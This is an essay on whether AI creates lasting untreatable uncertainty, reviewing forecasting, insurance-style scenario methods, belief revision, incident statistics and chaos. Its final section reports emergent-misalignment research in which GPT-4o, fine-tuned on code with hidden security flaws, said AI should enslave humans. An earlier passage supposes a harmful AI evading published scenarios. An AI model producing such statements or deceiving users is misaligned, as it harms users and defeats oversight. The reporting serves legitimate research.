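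The budget and the horizon correspond to the feasible study and the deadline in the working definition of a treatable uncertainty. But a high Q does not mean that an uncertainty is untreatable. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecaster predicts a 70% chance of heads before every toss and still scores 0.21. A larger budget cannot improve that score, even though the coin is an ordinary risk that any insurer could price. A low Q can also describe a useless system, since one that always fails is perfectly predictable. Measuring how far Q falls as the prediction budget grows is more informative, because a fall shows that part of the uncertainty was treatable.

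Estimating Q also requires a sample of similar cases. Developers can collect one for a car by sending it on thousands of trips. They can even forecast a language model's average error before training it, using "scaling laws" that relate the error to the amount of data, computing power and adjustable parameters. There is no such sample for a race between governments.

### Events nobody has imagined

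The car's engineers at least knew that trips can fail. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) covers catastrophes that analysts have not thought of and so cannot assign a probability. It sorts catastrophic events into three classes: those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. Once someone has imagined or observed an event, it never becomes unimagined again.

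Their model of losses comes from insurance. The total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ, where n = N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes occur at random, on average λ times per year, and the average loss from each is ξ, so the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. The full model also includes a slow trend and small random fluctuations, which the method omits to isolate sudden, large losses.

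To estimate λ and ξ for events that have never happened, Carpenter and colleagues propose a repeated cycle:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for the kinds of catastrophe that do occur.
4. The agency adds the two sets of estimates together, publishes the result and writes another story.

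The American government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program already does something similar for terrorism. It sends insurers descriptions of invented attacks and asks what they would have to pay. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta on a Tuesday morning, with a stated wind direction, so an insurer can look up which of its customers are in the affected area. However, the program does not ask for the odds of an attack, for which insurers have no records.

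In a hypothetical example of the combined estimate, an AI company has had two serious incidents in ten years, at an average cost of $50 million each. Based on this history alone, the rate is 0.2 incidents a year and the expected loss is $10 million a year. The agency then writes a scenario that has never happened, and the underwriters give it a 1% chance each year and a cost of $5 billion. This adds $50 million a year to the expected loss, bringing the total to $60 million a year.

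Analysts who rely on history might notice the scenario anyway. If they do so with probability π, their estimate falls short of the combined estimate by an average of (1 − π) × λ × ξ, where λ and ξ are the underwriters' figures for the imagined event. With π at 20%, the average shortfall is $40 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues call this shortfall a "bias", but they measure it against their own estimator, not the true figure. If the scenario's real chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, it adds only $0.5 million, which makes the true figure $10.5 million. In that case, the analyst who used history alone was nearly right, and the combined estimate was almost six times the true figure.

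Scenario writing therefore improves on the historical record only if the stories describe things that can really happen and people record and remember them. Analysts outside the process must also not have better informal estimates of these events. Most importantly, the underwriters' errors must not lean too far in one direction. The model assumes that errors in their loss estimates average zero, so the errors widen the range of estimates without moving the middle. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates can't be checked against reality if the catastrophe never happens.

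They expect the greatest benefit in the early rounds, before other analysts catch up. They also want the underwriters to be independent of the writers, so that even a frightening story can get a very low probability. That protection fails if the underwriters are as alarmed as the writers, and a regulator might then ban a harmless system. The model also treats catastrophes as independent of one another, although one newly discovered software flaw could set off a series of attacks. And an AI system with harmful aims might read the published scenarios and choose something that isn't in them.

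The agency can count the previously unimagined events it has now imagined, but it can't calculate what fraction of the total they make up, because nobody knows how many there were to begin with. A rise from ten new scenarios last year to fifty this year also wouldn't show that AI created the dangers, since the agency may have hired more writers.

### Making room for a new possibility

Someone who thinks of a new possibility has to decide what to do with the probabilities they already had. In Bayesian updating, the standard method of learning, a person starts with a complete list of possibilities, removes those that new evidence rules out, and scales up the probabilities of the rest. The method has no step for adding a possibility. Columbus could have given odds on reaching India, turning back or sinking, but a new continent was not on his list.

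That example comes from the economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, who proposed a rule for such cases. When a new possibility appears, the old ones give up probability in proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. If P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it, then for any two old possibilities A and B,

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

A planner might see a 60% chance that the number of translators will fall over the next ten years, a 30% chance that it will change little and a 10% chance that it will rise. The planner then realises that "translator" may no longer be a distinct job by then, so there would be no number to report. If this new outcome gets 20%, the other three share the remaining 80% in the old ratio of 6:3:1.

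| Outcome | Before | New outcome at 20% | New outcome at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer translators | 60% | 48% | 30% |
| Little change | 30% | 24% | 15% |
| More translators | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| No distinct job | not considered | 20% | 50% |

The last two columns both satisfy the rule because the rule does not set the probability of the new outcome. Karni and Vierø admit this and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has a similar gap, since it does not specify which probabilities to start with. That is a fair defence of the theory, but when AI has just created an uncertainty, the probability of the new outcome is the number people need most.

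Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choices, mainly that a discovery does not change a person's preferences between two bets that differ only in what they pay under the old possibilities. A planner who preferred a bet on "fewer" to a bet on "more" should still prefer it after thinking of the fourth outcome, as long as both bets pay the same if that outcome occurs.

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, accept that the rule follows from such assumptions but deny that rational people must always obey it. They argue that a new idea can change how a person understands the old possibilities and how these relate to one another, so there may be no clear line between the beliefs it affects and those it doesn't. The planner might reason that if firms can merge translation into other jobs, they can also keep fewer translators. That would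 make "fewer" more likely relative to "more", and the 6:1 ratio would have to change.

A defender of the rule could answer that the planner did two separate things, first thinking of a new outcome and then drawing a conclusion about an old one. Roussos (2024) makes a similar separation in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, in response to counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. In the first stage people revise their picture of what is possible, and in the second they extend their probabilities to it. This may save the rule for the second stage, but it helps a forecaster less, because a forecaster has to go through both stages and may change the old ratios along the way. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the theory so that a discovery can rule out some of the old possibilities.

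The old ratios can also shift because the person was not fully confident in them. Schipper (2025) gives an example in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*. Someone is 80% confident that two outcomes are equally likely, gives 20% to the view that the first is twice as likely as the second, and acts on whichever view is most probable. A new idea then splits both outcomes into finer ones. There are five ways to fill in the details of the even-odds view, so each gets 16%. The other view has only one, so it keeps its 20% and becomes the most probable. The person switches from even odds to two to one, although the idea brought no evidence for the change. A person who averaged the views would have kept the same odds.

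Unawareness also matters in the debate on longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions made now. It makes Greaves and Mogensen's question about comparing charities harder, because nobody can describe some of the distant effects, let alone give their odds. The comparison could change even if a donor followed reverse Bayesianism perfectly. Suppose a donation has an expected benefit of 10 units over all the outcomes the donor has considered, and the donor then thinks of another outcome with a 1% chance and a loss of 2,000 units. The expected value becomes 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 2,000, or about −10, so the donation now looks harmful even though the ratios between the old outcomes' probabilities are unchanged.

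Longtermists can reply that unknown benefits may offset unknown harms, but people who cannot describe either have little basis for assuming that they balance. A more modest reply draws on *Beyond Uncertainty*, in which Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can often predict that they will become aware of something they hadn't considered, especially when a technology is new, but not what it will be. When Icelanders built their country's first hydropower plant in 1904, they chose water over imported coal without considering the climate. They probably chose well, but were unaware of one of the best reasons for their choice. Someone who expects to be in a similar position has reason to keep options open, which is a way of coping with the uncertainty without treating it.

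### Estimating the share of surprises

Under the right conditions, statisticians can estimate the chance of meeting something new without knowing what it will be. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

Suppose a safety office has recorded 200 AI incidents and sorted them by type, and 30 of the types have occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a type not yet on record is 30/200, or 15%. This is because if you removed one of the 200 incidents at random, there would be a 15% chance of picking one of the 30 whose type occurred only once, and so of its type being absent from the other 199. If the next incident comes from the same process, the chance that its type is new should be about the same.

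Reserving some probability for unseen outcomes can supply the probability of a new outcome, which reverse Bayesianism leaves open. Schipper describes a person drawing from an urn who gives red a probability of 1/2, blue 1/4 and any new colour 1/4. After the person draws a green ball, one permissible update leaves the probabilities of red and blue unchanged, gives green 1/16 from the quarter reserved for new colours and keeps the other 3/16 for colours still unseen.

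The estimate depends on each observation coming independently from the same unchanging process, but new AI models change that process. Suppose the 200 incidents all involved chatbots, and companies then release agents that can make payments. Half of the next incidents involve these agents, and 60% of those are of types that no chatbot could produce. The other half still come from chatbots, with a 15% chance of a new type. The real chance that the next incident is of a new type is then 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 60%, or 37.5%. The office could not have estimated this figure from its 200 records, because none of them involved an agent that could make payments.

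Once the office has records of a few hundred incidents involving the new agents, it can make a fresh estimate, and the uncertainty becomes treatable. But if developers replace their models every few months, the records may always describe systems that people have stopped using.

If the office predicts that 15 of the next 100 incidents will be new types and then counts 38, the failed prediction is evidence that the process producing incidents has changed. Few other measures come as close to tracking a temporary increase as repeating this exercise each year, which could show whether the excess of new types grows and later shrinks.

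Such a series would still need careful handling. Dividing "wrong payment" into a separate type for each currency could raise the number of types seen once from 30 to 80, and the estimate from 15% to 40%, with no change in the world. Reports from thousands of users affected by a single fault are not independent observations. The estimate also covers how often surprises occur, not how bad they are, so an office could see fewer new types every year and still miss the most serious one.

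### Sorting by subject, and who gains from uncertainty

The simplest approach is to sort uncertainties by subject. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes nine "arenas" of uncertainty about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI means, what people will use it for, when it will arrive and what it will be worth. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

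The nine headings help check whether a list has left out a whole subject, but they can't be used to measure how much uncertainty there is, because one question can belong under several headings. For example, whether AGI will put translators out of work depends on how it is used, when it arrives and how it affects the economy, so a count by heading would include that question three times.

Belsunces Gonçalves also claims that promoters of AGI gain from keeping uncertainty alive. Ordinary product hype ends when customers can try the product. "Deep hype" lasts longer because it promises a transformation of civilisation at an indefinite date, which nobody can check now. The possibility that AGI is near gives investors a reason to hurry, and because it may also be far off, its promoters have not broken their word when it fails to appear. A vague definition lets a company change its plans without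 admitting failure. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that warnings of catastrophe can also serve promoters, by presenting them as the people who should be in charge of such a powerful technology.

The evidence consists of public statements by company leaders and investors. For instance, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted great abundance but has also said that the world would mostly go on in the same way after AGI. Such statements show that ambiguity exists alongside large investments, but not that anyone prolonged it on purpose, since people who honestly disagreed or changed their minds would make similar statements. A stronger test would be to check whether leaders become vaguer before they raise money, or whether companies with precise definitions raise less. The paper does not check either. Ambiguity can also cost companies money, for example if insurers charge more for risks they do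 not understand.

If the claim is even partly right, some uncertainty about AGI should be counted as treatable, because companies could reduce it by publishing a definition, a deadline and a test for success. It would remain only because they prefer not to reduce it. Other uncertainties on the list, such as how states will respond to AGI, would remain even if companies were completely open.

The tools count different things, so nobody can add their results into a single total.

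| Tool | What people can count with it | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Relative unpredictability | The forecasting error left by the best predictor they can afford, at a chosen horizon | Many similar cases with known results |
| Three classes of event | Scenarios that have moved from unimagined to imagined, or from imagined to observed | A full record of scenarios, and a steady effort in writing them |
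| Reverse Bayesianism | Nothing directly; it rescales old probabilities to fit a new possibility | A probability for the new possibility, and old ratios that still hold |
| Good-Turing estimate | The share of coming incidents that will be of unseen types | A fixed way of sorting types, and a process that stays the same |
| Sorting by subject | The subjects in which someone has noted an uncertainty | Headings that do not overlap |

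## Arguments about whether the increase would pass

The number of untreatable uncertainties will fall only if existing ones are resolved or become treatable faster than new ones appear, which a count at one moment cannot show. People who expect AI's effect to pass usually think that experience, or AI itself, will help resolve or treat uncertainties faster. Those who expect it to last think that new ones will keep appearing, or that some can never be resolved or treated.

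### A stock and its flows

An uncertainty no longer counts as one of the world's untreatable uncertainties when it becomes treatable, when events settle it, or when it stops mattering. For example, nobody needs to know how courts will treat contracts translated by a program that every firm has abandoned.

Suppose a country faces 100 untreatable uncertainties, and 10 go away each year. AI adds 20 a year for five years and 5 a year after that, and nothing else adds any. The total grows by 10 a year and peaks at 150 at the end of year 5. It then falls by 5 a year, so it takes another ten years to return to 100, at the end of year 15.

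If arrivals fall only to 10 a year, they match departures and the stock stays at 150 permanently, while at 15 a year it keeps growing.

| Arrivals per year after year 5 | Stock in year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 125 | 100 | 75 |
| 10 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 15 | 150 | 175 | 200 | 225 |

In all three rows, AI adds fewer uncertainties after year 5 than before it, but this slowdown is not enough to return the stock to its earlier level. Arrivals have to drop below departures and stay there for years.

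The table assumes that 10 uncertainties leave each year, however many there are. That would suit a country whose researchers and courts can deal with only so many questions at a time. But many uncertainties lapse on their own, and a larger stock would lose more of them. If a tenth of the stock leaves each year instead, the first five years raise it to about 141. If 10 then arrive each year, the stock falls to within 5 of 100 after about 20 years. If 15 arrive each year, it settles near 150. Under this assumption, a lasting increase in arrivals raises the stock permanently but can't make it grow without end.

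The speed at which AI adds uncertainties matters as well as the number. In the first example, AI adds 100 uncertainties in five years. If it added the same 100 over ten years, at 10 a year, the stock would not rise during that time. Nobody has real figures for any of these flows, so the example can only show which claims about them would make an increase temporary.

### Learning from experience

One reason to expect departures is that people learn about a new technology by using it. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) models this learning mathematically to explain why shares in innovative companies often soar and then collapse while a technology spreads. In the model, the technology would change the economy's average productivity by an unknown amount, which could be negative. People try it on a small scale and revise their estimate of the gain as results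 come in. If the estimate gets high enough, they adopt the technology throughout the economy, a step they cannot reverse.

Their uncertainty about the gain shrinks according to the formula

σ²(t) = 1 / [ 1/σ²(0) + (φ/s)² × t ]

Here σ(t) is the standard deviation of people's beliefs about the gain after t years, so a smaller σ means less uncertainty. The parameter φ is the speed at which productivity returns to its average after a shock, and s is the size of the random shocks that affect only the new sector.

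In their simulations, Pástor and Veronesi set σ(0) at 4 percentage points, φ at 0.3551 and s at 0.07. This makes 1/σ²(0) equal to 1/0.04², or 625, and each year of experience adds (0.3551/0.07)², or about 25.7. After eight years, when the simulated people decide whether to adopt the technology, the sum is about 831 and σ has fallen to 3.5 points. It would take about 73 years from the start for σ to fall to 2 points, half its initial value.

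Learning is slow here because the results are noisy. A year of experience is about as informative as one measurement with a standard error of 20 percentage points, and the gain people are trying to measure is probably only a few points. With less noise they would learn faster, but the model gives no general reason to expect uncertainty about a technology to disappear within a few years.

The uncertainty also becomes harder to pool as it shrinks. While the technology is used on a small scale, a bad result hurts few people, and investors can spread their money across many other ventures. Once adoption throughout the economy looks likely, a bad result would reduce almost everyone's wealth. Pástor and Veronesi looked for this change in the "beta" of railway shares, meaning how strongly they moved with other American shares. It rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to about 1.8 in 1856, then fell to about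 1.0 right after 1857, around the time they think the country had committed itself to railways. The beta of the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, doubled between 1997 and 2002 as the internet spread.

The railway figures are weak evidence of an increase that passed. Each estimate comes from only 36 monthly returns and has a wide margin of error. Pástor and Veronesi mention other troubles in 1857, including embezzlement at a large finance company, a cargo of government gold lost at sea and falling grain prices. Also, beta measures how share prices move together, so it could return to normal while people still had no idea what would happen to the towns that railways bypassed.

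The model also leaves out most of what makes an uncertainty untreatable. The people in it know how the economy works and know every number except the gain, which never changes. They start with the correct odds for the gain. In Knight's terms, they face a risk throughout, and experience reduces it.

The survey *Learning in Financial Markets* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) explains that uncertainty depends on how the quantity people are learning about changes. If the quantity is fixed, uncertainty falls towards zero. If it moves smoothly, uncertainty settles at some level above zero. If it can jump unobserved, uncertainty can rise again, because a surprising result suggests that the old data no longer apply.

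AI seems closer to the moving cases, since developers keep replacing their models. Suppose the true gain in the earlier example changed at random by about 1 percentage point a year. With the same noise, σ would rise from 4 points and settle at about 4.4. People would learn something every year but still end up slightly less certain than when they began, because their knowledge would go out of date faster than they could update it.

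### Better tools and slower change

AI could speed up this learning. Forethought, a research organisation, describes tools that could trace a claim to its source, show how often a speaker has been right, and give anyone forecasts as good as the best human forecasters'. AI could also bring knowledge from one group of experts to others who need it, and give people more time to think. In the example, such help could make up for a lasting inflow. If 15 uncertainties keep arriving each year after year 5 but AI doubles the departures to 20, the stock falls by 5 a year and returns to 100 in year 15.

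Much of this would help with uncertainties that were already treatable. A tool that finds the source of a claim is useful when somebody knows the answer, but no experts know the odds of a race between governments. The forecasting tools could help with some of the untreatable uncertainties, although Popper's argument about future discoveries applies to them too.

Forethought does not predict that things will improve. It also describes how AI could speed up technical progress beyond what people can follow, even with the best AI tools, and fill the world with plausible errors and invented evidence. People might stop thinking for themselves, or trust a poor tool because it was the first they used. Some governments and companies would confuse the public on purpose.

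Gains and losses in people's ability to work out what is true could both reinforce themselves. People with good tools are better at recognising and building others, and developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so accuracy and error can both accumulate. In the past, spreading confusion took human effort, and people had time to adapt to it. Forethought thinks AI could reduce both the effort required and the time to adapt. It considers it "decently likely" that people's ability to work out what is true will become much better or much worse than ever before. This is a reason for hope, but also for taking a lasting increase in untreatable uncertainties seriously. Forethought gives no separate odds for the two outcomes.

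A lasting increase is also less likely if new uncertainties arrive slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy gradually. They describe many "speed limits" between a new AI capability and its economic impact in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Firms have to build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulators. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their ideas, divides the process into four steps: someone invents a method, a company turns it into a product, people and firms adopt the product, and organisations, laws and customs change to suit it. The later steps depend on the earlier ones, and the process takes decades.

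Slow change gives people time to collect records. A bank that adopts an AI system in 2035 can look at what happened to the banks that did so in 2030. Some of this knowledge can come only from use, since, as *AI as Normal Technology* points out, tests of a model don't show whether the products built on it are useful. But slow change also leaves questions about the final effects open for longer. A language school founded this year might close before anyone knows how many translators a fully adapted economy needs.

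The premise about speed is open to dispute. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. If the pace picked up later, records from the slow years could mislead planners more than having no records, because they would trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor also use slow diffusion mainly to argue about the economy. For misuse, such as attacks by people with AI tools, they argue instead that governments should invest in resilience, meaning defences spread throughout society, because preventing the spread of AI depends on a single barrier that can fail. Resilience limits the damage from an attack but does not show how likely one is, so it is a way of coping with the uncertainty.

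### Kelly's age of ambiguity

In The Technium's *Our Uncertain Uncertainties*, technology writer Kevin Kelly notes a widespread feeling that the main questions about AI, including whether larger models keep improving and what AI does to employment, will be answered by 2029. He describes an alternative future in which AI keeps advancing, but each advance leaves the old questions open and raises new ones, because "the new is new in a new way". Economists would have to change how they define and measure employment, and researchers would have to revise their idea of what AI is. He imagines this lasting for 10 to 15 years.

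He lists ten signs that people could look for after five years. Five of them are questions that stay open:

- Leading researchers disagree about whether AGI has arrived.
- Reputable economists cannot tell whether productivity has gone up or down.
- Employment jumps in both directions without a clear pattern.
- Major court decisions leave as many questions as they answer.
- The United States and China cannot decide whether they are allies or adversaries.

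The other five concern how people feel and behave. Trust in the media and established institutions falls, anxiety reaches clinical levels, people put off marriage and other commitments, capital becomes more expensive, and nihilism becomes more respectable.

The second group would be poor evidence about AI, since people may marry later or distrust newspapers for many reasons. Kelly also attributes some of the uncertainty to the rise of China, migration and the effects of social media, all of which would cause uncertainty without AI. The first group is more relevant, but it needs a comparison with earlier times. Electric power appeared around 1880, and Pástor and Veronesi note that it did not raise American productivity until the 1920s. An observer in 1900 might well have reported Kelly's sign about productivity, although the question eventually had an answer.

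Kelly's mechanism also removes questions from the stock. When economists replace their definition of employment, a new question enters, but the old one stops mattering and leaves. The stock therefore grows only if advances add more questions than they remove. Kelly says they will, but he offers no count of past advances to support this.

Kelly writes that he is not predicting this future and hopes it will not happen. He thinks a combination of events might prevent it, such as AGI arriving beyond doubt within three years, China taking Taiwan, and companies finding ways to make media trustworthy. Even if this future happens, an increase that lasts a decade or more can be temporary. The increase in the first example takes 15 years to pass, as long as his whole scenario.

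### When trust replaces knowledge

Organisations may believe that AI has removed an uncertainty when it has not. Toby Pilditch's *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* examines this danger and distinguishes two reasons why it is hard to reason about the future. The first is the number of combinations. Three factors with ten possible states each have only 1,000 combinations, but 120 such factors have 10¹²⁰, far more than any computer could examine one by one. The second is deep uncertainty, which includes factors that nobody has put in the model.

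With more computing power, a planner can examine millions of combinations of wages, software quality and trade, and good methods can skip the unlikely ones. But if the planner leaves out the courts, and a copyright ruling turns out to decide how many translators have work, every combination will omit that factor. An AI system might reduce the planner's unawareness by suggesting the courts as a factor, but the planner would still need to know how the courts were likely to rule.

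Pilditch is most concerned with what happens after organisations start to rely on AI for complicated problems. It is hard to judge whether a forecast about such a problem was good, so mistakes go unnoticed. Users come to trust the system more than they should and check it less. Their skill declines, which makes them more dependent on it, and other organisations copy them. The harm from errors can then grow faster than the use of AI.

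This gets worse when many organizations make similar decisions. Suppose 100 language schools each forecast demand for translators separately, with typical errors of 20%. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel out, and the average forecast will typically be off by only about 2%. If all the schools use the same AI forecast, with the same typical error, the average will typically be off by 20%, and the country will train too many translators or too few.

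When Pilditch wrote this in January 2024, there was no good evidence that AI reasoned about such problems better than people. Researchers have since measured the accuracy of AI forecasts, and some of the results are strong. These results don't refute the argument, because users could misjudge how good even a very good system is. But measuring accuracy suggests a remedy, since Pilditch asks only for accurate knowledge of how well AI performs on different kinds of problem, not for perfect AI. People can get that knowledge by checking AI forecasts against outcomes when questions resolve quickly, but misplaced trust could last for decades on questions that take that long to resolve.

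If planners stop listing a question because an AI system has given them a confident answer, the count of uncertainties falls even though nobody has usable odds for that question. A survey could then record the increase as temporary while it was still going on.

### Limits that no predictor can remove

Some uncertainties may remain untreatable however good AI becomes. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that chaos limits prediction. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, it is about 1,000 times larger after ten days. A forecaster who measured the starting state 1,000 times more precisely would therefore gain only ten more days, and quantum effects make perfect measurement impossible. Detailed weather forecasts for more than about ten days ahead are already less accurate than historical averages for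 the same place.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Almost anyone can play noughts and crosses perfectly. In chess, people play well below the best possible level, so computers can beat them. In pinball, no intelligence can plan the next shot if the ball will first bounce more than a few times. The page suggests that parts of the human brain are like pinball. Networks of neurons can behave chaotically, with errors growing in less than a second, so even an exact copy of a brain might soon do something different from the original.

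It is less clear how much this limits AI. Several readers replied to Heninger and Johnson that intelligent agents can act on a system instead of just predicting it. A good pinball player, for example, keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where it bounces most. One reader argued that chaotic systems are steerable because a tiny push can have a large effect. Others answered that steering works only while the agent keeps watching and correcting.

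Uncertainty about a chaotic system can still be treatable, because people can often predict the system's statistics when they cannot predict its course. An insurer can use rainfall records to price cover against a wet harvest years ahead, without knowing the weather on any particular day. The uncertainty becomes untreatable when the statistics themselves change unpredictably, as Heninger and Johnson say happens in some chaotic systems. AI Impacts thinks markets probably contain some chaos, but that this is hard to prove.

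Chaos is also much older than AI. The uncertainty about next month's weather is among the 100 in the initial stock, so it cannot by itself keep the total above its earlier level. Chaos would do that only if AI made more decisions depend on chaotic systems or created new chaotic systems, for example by letting thousands of trading programs react to one another within milliseconds.

Cass Sunstein of Harvard Law School argues for a similar limit in a working paper summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*. He disputes some people's view that AI could succeed where the central planners of the twentieth century failed, by processing the information they couldn't. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that people can neither predict events in sufficiently complex systems nor fully explain them afterwards. Sunstein thinks AI will have the same difficulty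 because nobody can collect enough data. For example, whether two strangers fall in love may depend on the weather that morning and on something that happened to one of them in childhood.

Sunstein's main evidence is a contest in which 160 research teams used machine learning to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents. The teams had years of unusually detailed data, but he reports that their models did "only slightly better" than chance. The contest took place before today's large AI models existed, so it is poor evidence about what they can do. A better model might not have helped much, though, if the information that mattered was missing from the data.

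An uncertainty can be treatable even when individual lives can't be predicted. Like Knight's fire insurers, a housing agency could plan from a good estimate of how many families will lose their homes, without knowing which ones. Sunstein's argument is stronger for events that happen once to a whole society, such as a political upheaval, because there are no similar cases to average over. He accepts that AI can sometimes forecast better than people and that its ranges of probability may narrow over time, but he expects some ranges to stay too wide to be useful. If so, AI will never eliminate all untreatable uncertainties, although it could still leave fewer than there were at the start.

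### Whether AI can dissolve Knightian uncertainty

Founding a company resembles Knight's example of enlarging a factory, and researchers who study entrepreneurs disagree about how much AI can reduce the uncertainty involved. Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Futures Computable?*, divide that uncertainty into four linked problems. Actor ignorance is what the founder does not know. Practical indeterminism means roughly that the future is not settled enough for anyone to calculate it. Agentic novelty comes from people doing things that no one has done before, and competitive recursion comes from rivals responding to each other's moves.

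A founder who plans to sell AI translation to hospitals would face several kinds of uncertainty. AI may quickly remove some of the founder's ignorance by finding out what hospitals pay now. It helps less if hospitals have not decided what they want, or if someone is about to invent a different service. If rivals use similar AI to predict what the founder will do, each forecast depends on the others. Townsend and colleagues conclude that parts of these problems are computationally irreducible, as Wolfram said of some programs.

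The reply by Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*, focuses on the concept itself, as its title indicates. Stratos Ramoglou returns to the subject with Yanto Chandra and Qian Jin in the Journal of Management Studies' *Opportunity or Machine Hallucination?*, where they argue that generative AI "radicalizes uncertainty". Founders used to be short of ideas, but a program can now produce any number of convincing ones, and founders can be sure which are real opportunities only after trying them. The three describe an entrepreneur who spends a year and personal savings on a health supplement because AI analysis wrongly indicated a gap in the market.

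If AI supplies many more ideas but a smaller share of them are good, the share of good ideas among those a founder accepts could also fall, even if the founder's judgement stays the same. Suppose a founder accepts 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. From 10 ideas, of which 2 are good, the founder would accept on average 1.6 good ones and 1.6 bad ones, so half of the accepted ideas would be good. From 1,000 ideas supplied by AI, of which 20 are good, the founder would accept on average 16 good ones and 196 bad ones, so fewer than 8% of the accepted ideas would be good.

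If the founder knew these rates, the uncertainty would be a risk. An investor with shares in hundreds of such companies could learn them from experience, so the problem is worst for people who get only one or two attempts. For these people, Ramoglou, Chandra and Jin recommend rules of thumb suited to the situation, used mainly to eliminate bad ideas. They want people to do the eliminating because they think people have a more realistic sense of what is possible than AI does. These rules would help a founder choose without supplying the odds.

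The two sides disagree less about AI's limits than about what should follow from them. Weiser and von Krogh, in *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, are more optimistic but don't claim that the uncertainty disappears. They think AI can support each stage of a human decision by scanning for problems, suggesting alternatives and modelling scenarios. Suggesting alternatives makes people aware of possibilities they had missed, but it can also add to the things they know they cannot predict.

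*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that leading models' forecasts correlated more strongly with ventures' actual results than managers' and investors' forecasts did, so the claim that AI cannot judge new ventures at all now looks too strong. Correlations can show that a forecaster tells better ventures from worse ones, but a lender setting an interest rate also needs to know how many of the better ones will fail, which correlations don't show.

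## Controlled experiments on AI behaviour and AI forecasting

Researchers can test parts of this dispute directly. They can check whether AI systems behave in ways that informed people failed to foresee, which would be evidence that AI creates uncertainties. They can also check whether AI forecasts give people better probability estimates than they had before, which would be evidence that AI removes some.

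Both kinds of experiment are biased towards treatable uncertainties, because researchers can experiment only on things they can repeat, and they can count whatever they can repeat. By the time a published experiment reports a surprising effect and its rate, the uncertainty about that effect is at least partly treatable. Experiments are therefore much better evidence that people were surprised than that an uncertainty is untreatable.

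### Misbehaviour learned from insecure code

Developers often "fine-tune" a finished language model by training it further on a small set of examples of one task. In February 2025 Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and several colleagues reported that this could change a model's behaviour far outside the task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a novice asks for simple code and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. The new model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also sometimes answered unrelated questions by saying that AI should enslave humans, or by choosing leading Nazis as dinner guests. The team called this "emergent misalignment". A model is misaligned if its behaviour conflicts with what its developers and users want.

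Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) gives the rate of clearly misaligned answers as 20% on one set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, discussed both figures on the podcast AXRP (2025). The 20% figure comes from the questions on which misaligned answers were most common, so 5.9% is a better guide to the model's general behaviour. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers in thousands of samples.

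The team then varied the training data to find the cause. Models showed little or no misalignment when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a computer security class. The misalignment seems to have come from hiding the flaws from the user. GPT-3.5 Turbo misbehaved less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini did so only when asked for code, so a developer who tried the dataset on the cheapest model first might have seen nothing wrong.

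Before publishing, the team asked AI and safety researchers what they expected such an experiment to find. Evans told AXRP that people "really did not predict this kind of thing". In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he called this exercise "a little survey" and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the result. This is direct but weak evidence that experts were surprised. Evans describes the answers only in general terms, so it is unclear whether the respondents thought the effect very unlikely or had never considered it.

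The way the team found the effect is better evidence that nobody had thought of it. They were studying whether models could describe their own habits, and the insecure-code model rated its own alignment 40 out of 100. Out of curiosity, Betley began asking it open-ended questions. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment* he writes that they were very lucky, because the discovery depended on several steps, any of which could easily not have happened. Evans thinks the original GPT-4, which predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, might already have shown the effect. If so, developers fine-tuned models for about two years without knowing that this could happen.

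### From surprise to forecast

People could measure the effect once they knew about it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 27% to 35% of 1,344 samples from each of three models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Other teams have found rates from about 4% to 40%.

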